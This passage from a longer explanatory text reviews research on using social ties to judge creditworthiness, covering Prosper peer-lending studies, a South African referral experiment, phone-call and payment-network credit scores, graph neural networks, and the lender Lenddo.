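Lenders funded only 8.5 per cent of listings, so an extra 3.4 percentage points in the chance of funding was a large advantage. Borrowers whose friends had bid paid 0.6 points less interest, but their loans still earned lenders 6 points more than similar loans, so they deserved an even larger advantage. Group members got slightly cheaper loans but were worse risks.

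The returns are calculated on the harsh assumption that a borrower who is late once never pays again. On that assumption, the average Prosper loan lost 7.5 per cent a year. If only actual defaults count, it gained about 10 per cent. Freedman and Jin found a similar pattern across the kinds of tie when they used other definitions, so the comparisons between ties are more reliable than the returns themselves.

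### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as a tie. Lin and colleagues focused on friends and what each one did on the site. Freedman and Jin studied both friends and groups, and most ties in their data were group memberships or endorsements from people who did not bid. After endorsements became possible, 3,820 loans had a friend's endorsement but no bid from the friend, and only 1,025 had both. "Most borrowers with social ties" therefore refers mainly to people whose friends and groups had put no money at risk.

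Both studies found that borrowers whose friends had put money into their loans defaulted less than their credit records suggested.

The two studies' findings on groups are also more similar than they first appear. Lin and colleagues found fewer defaults in groups of alumni or colleagues and in groups from one locality, where somebody had usually checked the members' claims, and no effect in other groups. Freedman and Jin found that the chance of a loan being late or in default in a given month was 3.7 percentage points lower in alumni groups, and 4.7 points lower in groups based on a job, a place or personal acquaintance, than for other group loans. Groups with fewer than 100 borrowers did better than groups with more than 1,000, and groups made up mostly of lenders did much better than those made up mostly of borrowers.

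The two studies differ on whether lenders could tell good groups from bad ones. In the study by Lin and colleagues, members of alumni and employer groups paid interest rates about 1.2 percentage points lower. Freedman and Jin found no such discount for these groups compared with other groups, and concluded that lenders could not tell the difference.

The studies also cover different periods. Freedman and Jin's data begin in June 2006, when groups were at their height. In the third quarter of that year, 71 per cent of loans went to group members, but by mid-2008 only 11 per cent did. Lin and colleagues' data begin in 2007, and they finished the 2009 version of their paper before any of the loans had reached the end of its three-year term.

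Freedman and Jin's result for endorsements without money is also less solid than it looks in their table. They repeated the analysis on 8,179 loans whose listings had no photo, to rule out the effect of borrowers' looks. In that group, borrowers with a friend's endorsement but no bid were 1.4 points *less* likely to be late in a given month, although lenders still earned less on their loans. Friends' bids went with better repayment in every version of the test, by 5.7 points in this one.

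### Paid leaders and mutual bids

In the previous section's theory, people choose friends with their scores in mind. On Prosper, some of the incentive to form connections came from the site. To attract borrowers, it paid group leaders about $12 whenever a member's listing became a loan. This gave leaders a reason to recruit anyone who might get funded and to recommend them to strangers, though Prosper held back part of the payment until the borrower had made some repayments.

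This may explain why a leader's bid, unlike a friend's, was a bad sign. Suppose a leader put $50 into a member's loan to encourage other lenders. Borrowers on Prosper repaid about 80 per cent of the principal on average, so the leader could expect to lose about $10 before interest, less than the $12 reward. The bid would look like a vote of confidence but might cost the leader nothing. But on larger bids the expected loss would exceed the reward, and leaders who endorsed a loan supplied 5.5 per cent of it on average, or about $350 on a typical loan.

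Prosper stopped the payments to group leaders on 12 September 2007. The share of loans that a leader had both endorsed and bid on fell from 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2007 to 6 per cent in the fourth. Before the change, group members were 1.9 percentage points more likely than similar borrowers outside groups to be late or in default in a given month, but afterwards they were 1.3 points less likely. Group loans still earned lenders about 1 percentage point less than other loans, compared with 2.3 points less before.

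Some of this may have happened anyway, because groups had been shrinking for a year before the change. Loans that a leader had endorsed and bid on did not improve relative to other group loans, though they should have if the $12 was the only problem with leaders' bids. Freedman and Jin conclude that the reward encouraged gaming, but their evidence is better for groups as a whole than for the leaders' bids.

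Friends who both wanted loans could also bid on each other's listings. If Ann and Ben each bid $500 on the other's listing, the sums cancel out, but strangers see a friend's bid on both. Freedman and Jin found mutual bids on about 6 per cent of loans with a friend's endorsement and bid. Endorsements without money were easier to swap. Swaps occurred in 16 per cent of loans with a friend's endorsement, and the two endorsements were typically about 30 days apart.

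Mutual bids did little damage. Loans with mutual bids earned lenders 1.2 points less than loans with one-way bids from friends, a difference small enough to be chance, and about 5 points more than loans without any friend's endorsement. The borrowers were less likely to be late, and Freedman and Jin suggest that the lower return came from early repayment. Mutual bids may have remained informative because both friends had something at stake. If Ben defaults and Ann doesn't, she loses the $500 she lent him and still owes her own loan. Two people planning to default together would not face that risk, but there is no sign in the figures that this was common.

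Lenders gradually learned which ties to distrust. When a lender's first-month group loans went late, the lender put less money into group loans afterwards and chose new loans with higher returns. Lenders who belonged to a group also cut back on loans to their own group when those went bad, so charity towards fellow members explains little of the earlier favouritism. Lateness put lenders off every type of loan except those that a friend had endorsed and bid on, which were rarely late.

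Although group membership on Prosper gave lenders little favorable information about borrowers, it helped them learn from each other. Lenders reacted more strongly to late payments on loans made by other members of their group than to late payments on their own loans.

### Lenders against the credit score

Lenders misread groups, but they may still have judged borrowers well overall. In *Screening Peers Softly*, Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues (2016) obtained each borrower's exact Experian credit score, which lenders on Prosper never saw. They could therefore compare the lenders' judgments with a score based on the borrower's own record, using the same 17,212 loans made between February 2007 and October 2008. Almost 31 per cent of these loans defaulted.

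Lenders ask for more interest when they think a loan is risky, so the study used the auction's interest rate as a measure of their opinion. The interest rate had an AUC of 0.682, compared with 0.625 for the credit score, so the lenders ranked borrowers better than the score did.

Iyer and colleagues describe this as 45 per cent greater accuracy. They first subtract 0.5, the AUC that guessing would achieve, which leaves 0.182 for the lenders and 0.125 for the score. The raw AUC is only 9 per cent higher, but the gain of 0.057 is still big by the standards of credit scoring, where people consider a gain of 0.01 noteworthy.

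High interest rates might cause defaults by making loans harder to repay, in which case the lenders would only seem to be good forecasters. Iyer and colleagues tested this by comparing borrowers on either side of the borders between credit grades. Two borrowers with scores of 719 and 720 are almost equally creditworthy, but they fall into different grades and so pay different rates. They found no sign that the higher rate caused more defaults, although the estimate was imprecise. The lenders' accuracy also didn't come only from knowing the grade. Within each of the seven grades, the interest rate still ranked borrowers by risk of default better than the exact score did, though in grade E the difference could be chance.

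The comparison with the credit score was unequal, though, because the lenders could see income, employment, overdue debts and the borrower's own account of why she needed the money. A statistical model that Iyer and colleagues built from the standard financial facts, including the exact score, had an AUC of 0.710. Measured by how far AUC exceeds 0.5, the level of random guessing, the lenders were 87 per cent as accurate as the model. That model was fitted to loans made at the same time as those it was predicting. When it was fitted only to earlier loans and used to predict later ones, as a real lender would have to do, the lenders were 93 per cent as accurate.

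A typical Prosper loan had 115 bidders, 60 of whom became lenders, and the auction combined their opinions into one rate. A single loan officer would not have that help, and the study does not show how well any one lender would have done alone.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much social ties add to a person's own record. Iyer and colleagues added to their model the non-financial facts they could turn into numbers, including group membership, the number of friends' endorsements, the length of the text and the highest interest rate the borrower would accept. The AUC rose from 0.710 to 0.714. Adding the maximum rate alone produced 86 per cent of that gain, and adding all the other facts raised the AUC by only another 0.0005.

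So group membership and endorsements were of almost no help to a lender who made good use of the borrower's own record. The list did not include friends' bids, the one tie that both studies of friendship found valuable. But only 4 per cent of loans had an endorsement with a bid, so even a strong signal from these bids could not raise accuracy much across all borrowers.

The lenders' success did not depend on groups either. Among borrowers who belonged to no group, the AUC was 0.676 for the interest rate and 0.608 for the credit score, a wider gap than among all borrowers. Iyer and colleagues also found that lenders could use the rest of the listing, mostly its financial facts, to guess about a third of the differences in the hidden score within a grade. Group membership pushed their guesses slightly in the wrong direction, which fits Freedman and Jin's finding that lenders overrated groups.

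Lenders were better at ranking borrowers with good grades, but text, photos and other details that are hard to code mattered relatively more for borrowers with poor ones. For grades C and below, Iyer and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of what lenders inferred about the hidden score to such details. This gives some support to the commercial argument that unusual information is most useful where the ordinary record is weak, although the information here came mainly from the borrowers themselves, not from their friends.

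People who judge borrowers from photos also see their race. Lin and colleagues had assistants code the pictures in a sample of listings and found weak evidence that listings showing black adults were somewhat less likely to get funding. Loans to black borrowers had a 20 per cent higher hazard of default, so lenders may have treated race as a clue to risk. A borrower turned down for that reason would not have been judged on her own record, even though a person assessed her.

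### Do friends pick good borrowers or make them repay?

A friend's bid might be linked to better repayment for two reasons. The friend may know that the borrower is reliable, which economists call *screening*. Or the borrower may try harder because a friend would lose money in a default, which they call *enforcement*. Lin and colleagues favour screening because friends typically supplied less than 1 per cent of a loan, which they consider too little to create much pressure.

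Friends' bids on Prosper were not randomly assigned, so Prosper's data cannot settle the question. Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2012), in *You Can Pick Your Friends, But You Need to Watch Them*, found a way to settle it with a South African microlender that paid its clients for referring friends.

The lender offered half of its clients a bonus if the friend they referred repaid a loan. It offered the other half a bonus if it merely approved the friend's loan. Once it had approved a loan, it changed the terms for some of the referrers. It removed the repayment incentive from half of those who had been promised one, and added one for half of those who hadn't. This produced four groups:

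- referrers who chose a friend with repayment in mind and kept the incentive
- referrers who chose a friend with repayment in mind and then lost the incentive
- referrers who chose a friend only for approval and then gained the incentive
- referrers who chose a friend only for approval and never had the incentive

The researchers can measure screening by comparing referrers who lost the incentive with those who never had it. Neither group had a reason to press the friend to repay, so if the friends of those who lost it repay better, the referrers must have picked better borrowers. The researchers can measure enforcement by comparing referrers who picked friends under the same offer but had different incentives while the friend was repaying. The method works only if referrers do not expect their incentive to change.

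Bryan and colleagues found a large enforcement effect. An incentive of 100 rand, about $12, halved the default rate from 20 to 10 per cent. They found no evidence of screening.

Bryan and colleagues again report large enforcement effects and no evidence of screening in their later work, including the published article. A revised version, *Referrals* (2012), adds that people may pick friends who give in to pressure rather than friends who are good at repaying. Someone who expects a bonus for repayment might well refer a cousin who can't bear to let them down. The study's design can detect this, because the incentive would then have a bigger effect on friends whom referrers had chosen with repayment in mind.

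The researchers call the screening result an imprecisely estimated zero, so they could have missed a modest ability to pick good borrowers. The research centre J-PAL is more generous in *Testing for Peer Screening and Enforcement in Microlending*, saying that peer selection may be "only partly effective" at producing information for banks. Either way, the result counts against the claim by Lenddo's chief executive that people are very good at knowing who in their community is trustworthy. These clients had a financial incentive to use such knowledge, but the friends they referred were not detectably better at repaying.

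The experiment also weakens the argument that friends on Prosper had too little at stake to apply pressure. In South Africa, $12 was enough to halve defaults, and the smallest possible bid on Prosper was $50. Incomes and customs differ between the two places, so the effect on Prosper could have been much smaller, but a small stake can clearly still create pressure.

Prosper had tried a reward of about the same size, paying group leaders $12 mainly for getting a loan funded. Group members repaid worse than other borrowers until Prosper stopped the payments. The South African lender halved defaults by paying for repayment. When a lender pays a borrower's contacts to help, the condition for payment seems to matter more than the amount.

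Bryan and colleagues compared friends whom people had chosen under different incentives. They did not test homophily, which here would mean that clients who repay have friends who repay. Friends' records might still predict whether a borrower repays, even if friends are poor at picking out good borrowers. But a lender that only reads those records gets no help with enforcement, because friends who do not know about a loan and lose nothing if it fails have no reason to press the borrower to repay.

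## Phone-call networks as a source of credit scores

Borrowers on Prosper chose which friends to show to lenders. A phone company's billing records are more complete, because they list everyone a customer has talked to, when, and for how long. *The Value of Big Data for Credit Scoring* (Óskarsdóttir, Bravo and colleagues, 2020) used such records to test whether a bank could forecast defaults better if it knew whom its customers phoned. It could, but almost all the improvement came from how the customers themselves used their phones. Their contacts' missed payments added nothing once the model had the customers' phone use and the bank's own data.

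### Building the call network

An unnamed bank and an unnamed phone operator in the same country pooled anonymised data. The operator supplied five months of calls involving almost 90 million numbers, and the bank supplied data on more than two million customers. The researchers studied about 22,000 people who got a credit card from the bank during three months of 2015. They counted people as defaulters if they made three or more late payments in the following year. Just under 1,000 people, or 4.5 per cent, met that definition.

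The researchers linked two people if they had a phone call of at least five seconds in the three months before the applicant got the card. They knew whether a contact had paid late only if that contact was also a customer of the bank.

The simplest way to use this network is to count an applicant's late-paying contacts. To include risk from more distant contacts, such as friends of friends, the researchers also spread a risk score from late payers through the call network. One of their methods was Personalized PageRank, a version of the technique search engines use to rank web pages.

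Suppose Rosa is behind on her payments. Over three months she had 30 calls with Tom and 10 with Lena. Tom also had 10 calls with Karl, and Lena had 10 with Mia. Rosa starts with a score of 1 and the others with 0. In each round, everyone passes on 85 per cent of their score, divided among their contacts in proportion to the number of calls. The remaining 15 per cent of each score goes back to Rosa, because she is the source of the risk.

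| | Rosa | Tom | Lena | Karl | Mia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| When the scores settle | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

In the first round, Rosa passes on 0.85. Tom gets three-quarters of it because he accounts for three-quarters of her calls. In the second round, part of Tom's score reaches Karl, who has never spoken to Rosa. The scores rise and fall at first, then stop changing. A lender could use Tom's 0.32 as a measure of his exposure to late payers.

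The other method, *spreading activation*, works in the same way except that everyone keeps their own 15 per cent instead of sending it back to Rosa. As a result, the scores gradually lose their connection with her. If the process ran long enough in this network, Rosa and Tom would each end up with 0.33, Lena with 0.17, and Karl and Mia with 0.08 each. Those are their shares of all the calls, and they would be the same if Mia had been the late payer. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues stop the process once the changes are small, so the stopping point determines how much the scores still reflect the late payers. PageRank predicted default better in their tests, with an AUC of 0.834 against 0.806.

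Even under PageRank, people who make more calls tend to get higher scores. An exposure score therefore reflects both how close someone is to late payers and how much they use the phone.

### Calling habits and contacts' defaults

The models used three kinds of data. The bank data covered age, marital status, place of residence and spending from a debit account in the month before the card. The second kind described the applicant's own calling habits, such as the number and length of calls made and received at night or on Tuesdays. The third covered late payments by the applicant's contacts and included the exposure scores. Only the third kind makes a score network-based, because calling habits are part of the applicant's own record, even though the data come from a phone company.

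The best models were *random forests*, which combine the votes of hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. The researchers fitted the models on 70 per cent of the applicants and tested them on the rest.

| Data in the model | AUC | Bank's profit on the test group |
|---|---|---|
| Bank data | 0.899 | $613,628 |
| Own calling habits | 0.870 | $619,328 |
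| Bank data and own calling habits | 0.923 | $581,912 |
| Own calling habits and contacts' late payments | 0.915 | $530,940 |
| All three | 0.922 | $570,690 |

Adding calling habits to the bank data raised the AUC by 0.023, which is a large gain in credit scoring. Adding contacts' late payments as well did not change it. Contacts' late payments helped more when the model had no bank data, raising the AUC from 0.870 to 0.915. So a lender that knew nothing about an applicant's finances might gain from scoring the applicant's contacts, provided it could find out which of them had paid late.

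Óskarsdóttir and colleagues also ranked the variables by how much accuracy the full model lost without each one. Fourteen of the top twenty, including the top nine, described the applicant's own calls. Of the six that described contacts, five counted contacts with low exposure or no late payments. The researchers take these counts as a sign that having no high-risk contacts predicts repayment. But someone who talks to more people will usually have more low-risk contacts, so the counts may partly measure how sociable the applicant is.

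Callers resembled their contacts only weakly. Links between two defaulters were 13 per cent rarer than in a random network, and links between a defaulter and a non-defaulter were 19 per cent rarer, so defaulters had fewer links overall. If 4.5 per cent of the people in the network were defaulters, these figures would mean that about 4.8 per cent of defaulters' contacts were also defaulters, compared with 3.6 per cent of non-defaulters' contacts. The difference is real, but too small for a contact's default to help much in predicting whether a particular caller will default.

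Call data looks less useful when judged by profit than by AUC. The researchers assumed that a good customer earns the bank 5 per cent of the card's limit, that refusing a good customer costs the same amount, and that a defaulter costs 80 per cent of the money drawn. A defaulter who has used the whole limit cancels the profit from 16 good customers with the same limit. On these assumptions, calling habits alone earned the bank 0.9 per cent more than bank data alone. Combining the two earned 5 per cent less than bank data alone, and using all three kinds of data earned 7 per cent less, because the combined models turned down more applicants. The combined models rank first on a second measure in the paper, the highest profit a lender could expect from each model.

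The AUCs themselves should also be treated with caution. Logistic regression, the standard method in the industry, gave an AUC of only 0.587 with bank data alone and 0.612 with all the data together. The paper suggests that the relationships in the data are too irregular for a simple method to capture. But it also says that newer methods have usually improved only slightly on logistic regression, so a jump from 0.59 to 0.90 on the same bank data is surprising. The comparison between kinds of data is probably more reliable than the level of accuracy.

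Óskarsdóttir and colleagues think refusing people credit because of their social network would be unfair discrimination. They propose using call data only in an applicant's favour. A credit score typically awards points for each range of a variable, so a lender could give a neutral number of points for any range that would lower the score. But if the lender approves the same number of people as before, an applicant with a neutral result can still be refused because others gained points from their call data.

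### A test that used the answer

Westland, Phan and Tan (2018), in *Private Information, Credit Risk and Graph Structure in P2P Lending Networks*, also studied the phone records of 784 people who had borrowed through a lending company in Asia, about 19 per cent of whom had defaulted. The researchers tried to predict the profit on each loan from the shape of the borrower's call network, such as how many people it connected and how tightly. The data did not include the contacts' own repayments.

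The shape of the network alone explained 5.5 per cent of the variation in profit. The types of business near where borrowers used their phones explained 18.9 per cent, and data on the loans explained 82.1 per cent. Adding the network and location data to the loan data raised the share explained to 86.3 per cent.

The 82.1 per cent is not a fair benchmark, though. The researchers calculated profit as the amount of the loan times its interest rate, or zero if the borrower defaulted, and the loan data consisted of amounts, interest rates and defaults. The model therefore already had most of the information needed to calculate profit. The calls also took place after the loans had begun, so a lender deciding on an application would not have records of them. Someone who is falling behind on payments may phone different people or phone less, so the network might partly reflect the default it was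 meant to predict.

### What happens as borrowers build a history

The bank in the study by Óskarsdóttir and colleagues had no credit history for its card applicants, and the researchers did not have credit-bureau scores. The call data may have looked useful partly because the model based on applicants' own records had little data. Muñoz-Cancino, Bravo and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the dynamics of credit history and social interaction features* by following borrowers from their first loan and checking each month whether data about their contacts still helped.

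The study used records from a Latin American bank on 76,209 individuals and 20,835 companies that got their first loan in 2018. It fitted separate models for each of the first twelve months after the loan, and each model predicted whether the borrower would fall more than 90 days behind in the following year. One set of models used only the borrower's current debts and arrears, a second set added their recent history, and a third set added data on their contacts.

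The contacts came from official and economic ties instead of phone calls. Individuals' networks consisted mainly of spouses, parents and children, while companies' networks consisted of owners, employees and business partners. For each borrower, the researchers averaged the contacts' debts and arrears and measured how much they varied. This resembles the averaging rule in Facebook's patent, except that the borrower's own record stayed in the model and the data determined the average's weight.

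For individuals, contacts improved the forecasts most in the first month. The gain shrank as the borrowers' own repayments accumulated, and by the end of the year it had almost disappeared. For about the first six months, each extra month of a borrower's own history made the forecasts more accurate. After that, further gains were too small to distinguish reliably from chance. So for the typical individual borrower, family records made up for a short history for a few months at most. The model of Wei and colleagues predicts this pattern, since friends' records lose weight as the applicant's own record becomes more precise.

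For companies, by contrast, data about contacts raised the AUC for new borrowers by about 10 per cent and kept helping throughout the year. The researchers also estimated how much of each prediction came from the contacts' data. For companies this share was 64 per cent in the first month and settled at around 40 per cent after six months. For individuals it was much lower from the start and fell almost in a straight line.

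One reason may be that a company's customers and suppliers can cause its problems. If a large customer stops paying its bills, the company may soon miss its own payments, however good its record has been. A parent's old arrears don't change from month to month like this, and the child's own repayments soon provide the same information.

An earlier study from the same group, *On the combination of graph data for assessing thin-file borrowers' creditworthiness* (2021), used the same data sources. It also found that network data improved forecasts much more for people and companies applying for credit than for existing borrowers.

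### Graph neural networks

In the studies above, researchers decided in advance how to summarise an applicant's contacts, for example by averaging their arrears or spreading a score with fixed percentages. A *graph neural network* learns how to do this from past defaults. Each person starts with a list of numbers, such as income and debts. The model averages the lists of a person's contacts, then uses adjustable weights to combine that average with the person's own list into a new one. Repeating the step brings in contacts of contacts. The software adjusts the weights until the model's predictions match the known defaults as closely as possible.

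Suppose Tom owes 20 per cent of his yearly income and his contacts owe 60 per cent on average. If the model has learned a weight of 0.8 for a person's own debts and 0.3 for the contacts' average, Tom's new number is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.34. If contacts' debts did not help predict default, training would move the second weight towards zero. A real model uses hundreds of numbers for each person and passes the results through non-linear functions.

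A graph neural network does not necessarily score people by their contacts, because it works on anything that a researcher can draw as a network. Yang and Vasistha (2026), in *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction*, applied one to 307,511 loan applicants in a data set from the lender Home Credit. Their network had about 31 million points, but it linked each applicant only to that applicant's own earlier loans, instalments and card balances, so the scores were based on applicants' own records. On its own, the graph neural network had an AUC of 0.740, worse than the 0.769 of *boosted trees*, a method that works on an ordinary table of the same data. The best results came from adding the graph neural network's output to the table.

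*Credit Scoring with Dynamic Multilayer Graph Neural Networks* (2024) linked American mortgage borrowers only if they lived in the same area or used the same mortgage company. Linked borrowers may never have met, so any gain from the links would come from shared circumstances, such as a fall in local house prices, rather than friendship.

The Chinese payment company Tencent has data on ties between people who know each other. In *Dynamic Graph Learning with Static Relations for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025), Yuan, Liu and colleagues used these data to forecast defaults in two groups of users, one of 458,739 and the other of about a million. Around 8 per cent of each group defaulted. The researchers linked users who had sent each other money and found that most people exchanged money with a small, stable set of others. They also linked users to the shops they paid.

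Yuan and colleagues improved on existing graph methods by 0.85 to 2.5 per cent by combining the two networks. But all six of the methods they started from were graph neural networks, so the comparison doesn't show how much contacts' data would add to a good model based only on a person's own record. One result does suggest that a person's own data is important. The simplest of the six methods, which averages a person's numbers together with their contacts' numbers, had an AUC of 0.760 on the smaller group, compared with 0.797 for a method that keeps the two separate. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the simpler method loses important information about the person.

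Their main example of a useful link between two people also concerns the applicant's own conduct. A user who makes several purchases from one shop in a short time and then receives a transfer may be turning credit into cash. The transfer is evidence of this regardless of the other person's credit record.

In *Tell me who your friends are* (2021), Skoltech, a Russian university, describes its researchers' work with a large European bank. Their network linked clients who had sent each other money, and it outperformed models that used only the client's own data. The university called the improvement quite significant, while *On the combination of graph data for assessing thin-file borrowers' creditworthiness* puts the gain in AUC at 0.4 per cent. Both descriptions may be fair, since a bank with millions of loans can profit from a small gain.

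The clearest recent improvement over models that use only a borrower's own records is for businesses. *DefaultGNN* (2026) describes a graph neural network that linked firms to their buyers and sellers. The researchers tested it with Techfin Ratings, a licensed credit rating agency that already scored firms on their own financial and operating data. They added the model's forecasts to the agency's score and simulated which firms a lender would then approve.

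| | Approved on the agency's score | Approved with the network added | Default rate among approved firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 51.57% | 58.52% | 0.41% before and after |
| Sole proprietors | 36.13% | 47.24% | 0.14% before, 0.11% after |

For every 1,000 sole proprietors who apply, the lender would approve about 111 more and expect the same number of defaults as before, roughly one per 2,000 applicants. With defaults this rare, a few more or fewer would change the rates noticeably. Still, the higher approval rates fit the finding of Muñoz-Cancino and colleagues that business ties keep adding information. Sole proprietors, who tend to have thinner financial records, gained more than companies. *DefaultGNN* compares firms by type, not by the length of their credit history, so it does not show whether the gain shrinks as that history grows. Neither do the studies of Tencent's users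 and the European bank's clients.

### People missing from the data

All of these studies use data on people or firms with observed repayments. The 22,000 people in the call study had all received a card, so the study cannot show how well calls would have predicted repayment among applicants the bank turned down.

Testing a model only on people a bank has accepted can make call data look better than it is. Suppose the bank refuses everyone whose account has been overdrawn. Overdrafts then cannot help a model tell good payers from bad ones among the people the bank accepts, so the AUC of the bank data falls. The bank did not select people by their calls, so calling habits still vary as much as before, and call data will seem to add more than it would among all applicants.

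Óskarsdóttir and colleagues argue that call records could bring credit to the two billion adults without a bank account, but their sample included none of them, because every applicant had been using a debit account at the bank. Late payments would be much harder to trace among people with no account, so repayments would be unknown for both the applicant and the applicant's contacts.

### If callers knew about the score

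People in these studies had no reason to change their calls or transfers to improve a score. They might if they knew that a lender was watching, and phone habits are easy to change. A five-second call was enough to create a link. Unlike the friendships in the model of Wei and colleagues, it only required the other person to pick up the phone.

In the example with Rosa, if Tom halves his calls with her from 30 to 15, his exposure falls from 0.32 to 0.26. But Lena's rises from 0.14 to 0.20, although she has changed nothing, because she now accounts for a larger share of Rosa's calls. If Tom instead tries to look safer by increasing his calls to Karl, who has never paid late, from 10 to 40, his exposure rises to 0.35, because the risk he passes to Karl comes back to him through the same calls. Karl's exposure also rises, from 0.07 to 0.17. In a real network with millions of callers, each change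 would be much smaller, but its direction could be just as hard to guess.

Applicants could try to game the score by changing their own calling habits, without knowing anything about other people's debts. The published rankings show that the length of calls at night mattered, but not whether long calls raised or lowered the score, so an applicant could not use them to copy the pattern of a good payer. Keeping the rules secret would make gaming harder, but it would also make it harder for honest applicants to see why a lender had refused them.

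Maxim Panov, who led the work on the bank-transfer model at Skoltech, said that complex neural networks are vulnerable to *adversarial attacks*, small changes to the input designed to mislead the model. Someone might, for example, send a few small payments to clients with excellent records. Panov's team did not know how their model would respond to such attacks, and he said they could not yet use it in a working bank for this reason.

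## Lenddo and the loan apps that copied phone contacts

Lenddo considered applicants' friends when deciding whether to lend, whereas the studies of phone calls and bank transfers tested scores on past loans. Two American entrepreneurs, Jeff Stewart and Richard Eldridge, started the company in 2011 and lent first in the Philippines, then in Colombia and Mexico.

Stewart told Renton (2017), in *Podcast 91*, that the idea for Lenddo came from employees in the Philippines who kept asking him and Eldridge for loans. He thought an algorithm could predict repayment from what people did on their phones and on social media. To build one, he needed records of who had repaid a loan, matched with online data about the same people, but banks had only the repayment records. In 2010 he offered to pay several banks to make loans, bad ones included, so that he could collect the matching data. None agreed,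 so Lenddo set up three lending companies of its own.

Lenddo's typical customer might be a call-centre worker in the Philippines who earned $450 a month and borrowed about a month's pay, according to Hempel (2014) in *Can this tiny startup be the definitive lender*. Limtingco (2012), in *What is Lenddo?*, put the interest at 0.99 to 2.49 per cent a month.

### How the score used friends

Applicants let Lenddo read accounts such as Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter, Yahoo and email, and got a score from 0 to 1,000. The score estimated how much of its debt a group of people with that score would repay. *It's all about who you know* (2016), a Harvard student's post, also lists phone data such as browsing history and battery levels. The profile of Lenddo in *The Digital Financial Services (DFS) Ecosystem*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), counts more than 17,000 variables, including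 the grammar and vocabulary of a customer's emails.

At first Lenddo mainly looked at what it knew about an applicant's friends, according to a December 2011 article in TheBlaze that relayed a report from the New York Observer's Beta Beat. If one of her best Facebook friends had repaid a loan, that counted in her favour. A friend who paid late counted against her in proportion to how close the two were, according to *Web Tracking* (2015). Stewart called the method "PageRank for people", according to Privacy International's *Fintech's dirty little secret?* The phone-call study also used PageRank, to spread risk from late payers. Stewart said that even friends of friends of friends helped to predict repayment.

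An early version of Lenddo's score was easy to game by sending out invitations. In July 2011, according to Weintraub's *Lenddo Sells Microloans in Philippines, Eyes Expansion to World's Emerging Middle Class*, members earned more points towards their score the more "Lenddo friends" they added. By the time of ITU's profile, close relationships, which are harder to fake, counted for more than the number of friends.

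Lenddo can't have known how most of these friends handled debt. ITU says it made nearly 16,000 loans in its years as a lender. By January 2015 more than 250,000 people had joined in the Philippines alone, according to NextBillion's *Banks Are Now Handing Out Loans to People They'd Normally Shun* (2015), a reprint of a Wired story. Even if every loan had gone to a different member there, only about one in sixteen would have had a repayment record with Lenddo. Hempel gives a higher count, "tens of thousands" of loans, but most members still wouldn't have had one. For members who hadn't borrowed, Lenddo could see whom they knew and how they behaved online, which is weaker evidence than the credit records in the model of Wei and colleagues.

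### Friends as evidence and friends as pressure

To get a loan, a member had to choose a "trusted network" of at least three people. In 2011 those people needed a decent credit history.

Before Lenddo approved a loan, the applicant's trusted network was evidence of whether she would repay. Someone who can get three people with good records to vouch for her is probably a better risk than someone who can't, partly because people tend to have friends like themselves and partly because friends who doubted her could refuse.

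After the loan, the same people could see whether she was repaying, according to Americas Quarterly's *Business Innovator*. Their scores fell if she defaulted and rose if she paid on time. Knowledge at Wharton reported that Lenddo would also tell customers' Facebook friends about unpaid loans. The company told Limtingco that in most cases the borrower's community had "enforced repayment via social pressure", because a default also hurt its members' own scores and access to loans.

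Lowering a friend's score after a default served both as evidence about the friend and as pressure to get the loan repaid, but these purposes call for reductions of different sizes. Suppose Ana lists Ben as a friend and then defaults. As evidence, her default should lower Ben's score only as much as friends' defaults predict each other, which they did only weakly in the phone-call study. As pressure, a larger reduction works better because Ben will try harder to make Ana pay. A lender that enlarges the reduction for that reason will underrate Ben and may refuse him a loan he would have repaid. Lenddo kept its formula secret, so outsiders could not tell which purpose determined the size of the reduction.

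Research on other lenders suggests that if Lenddo's borrowers repaid well, pressure from their friends may have mattered more than the score. On Prosper, friends with money at stake were informative about borrowers, but the South African experiment found a strong effect from pressure and no sign that people picked good borrowers. The friends of Lenddo's borrowers had future loans at stake, which gave them a reason to call and press for repayment.

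### The argument about people without credit records

Lenddo defended its method by arguing that banks could not score these people at all. Stewart told Renton that in many of the countries where Lenddo operated, only 5 or 6 per cent of the population had any product from a formal financial institution, and that people without credit find it very hard to get any. He said some central banks had themselves introduced Lenddo to local lenders. He compared the method to microfinance, in which a lender such as Grameen Bank in Bangladesh relies on a borrower's neighbours to judge and encourage her.

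Lenddo's customers earned roughly ten times as much as the people microfinance usually serves, and they needed social media accounts to apply. Most were salaried workers whom banks had overlooked. That is a real gap in lending, but a narrower one than "financial inclusion" suggests.

In Colombia, Lenddo and Banco Colpatria launched a credit card that depended on the customer's reputation on social networks. Lenddo's chief executive for the Americas told Euromoney's *Digital banking* that 2,000 people applied in the first month, more than double what the companies had expected. He took this as proof that social data opens up credit to a segment that others had ignored. The applications show only that people wanted the card, and he did not say how many applicants got one or paid their bills.

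### What is known about defaults

Nearly everything known about repayment at Lenddo comes from the company itself. Stewart told Wired that default rates were in the "low single digits", about the same as the microfinance average. In the same month Anthony Noel, Lenddo's business development director, said that its bad-loan ratio was better than that average, according to PYMNTS's *Lenddo To Sell its Creditworthiness Algorithm Service Instead of Loans*. Americas Quarterly gives a repayment rate above 95 per cent without citing a source. These figures are compatible and may be right, but no independent audit has confirmed them.

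A low default rate would also not show that the score worked, because a lender can get one by approving only very safe applicants or by pressing hard for payment. Stewart said Lenddo deliberately made some loans to people it expected to default, which is a good way to test a score. But the results never appeared in a form others could check.

The only published comparison of Lenddo's score with traditional credit scores is of how well they rank borrowers. The Harvard post, citing a trade publication, reports a Gini coefficient of 0.32 to 0.39 for Lenddo's score in the Philippines and 0.25 to 0.32 for traditional scores. In credit scoring the Gini coefficient is twice the AUC minus one, so these figures correspond to AUCs of 0.66 to 0.695 and 0.625 to 0.66. The midpoints of the AUC ranges differ by 0.035, which would be a large gain for a lender.

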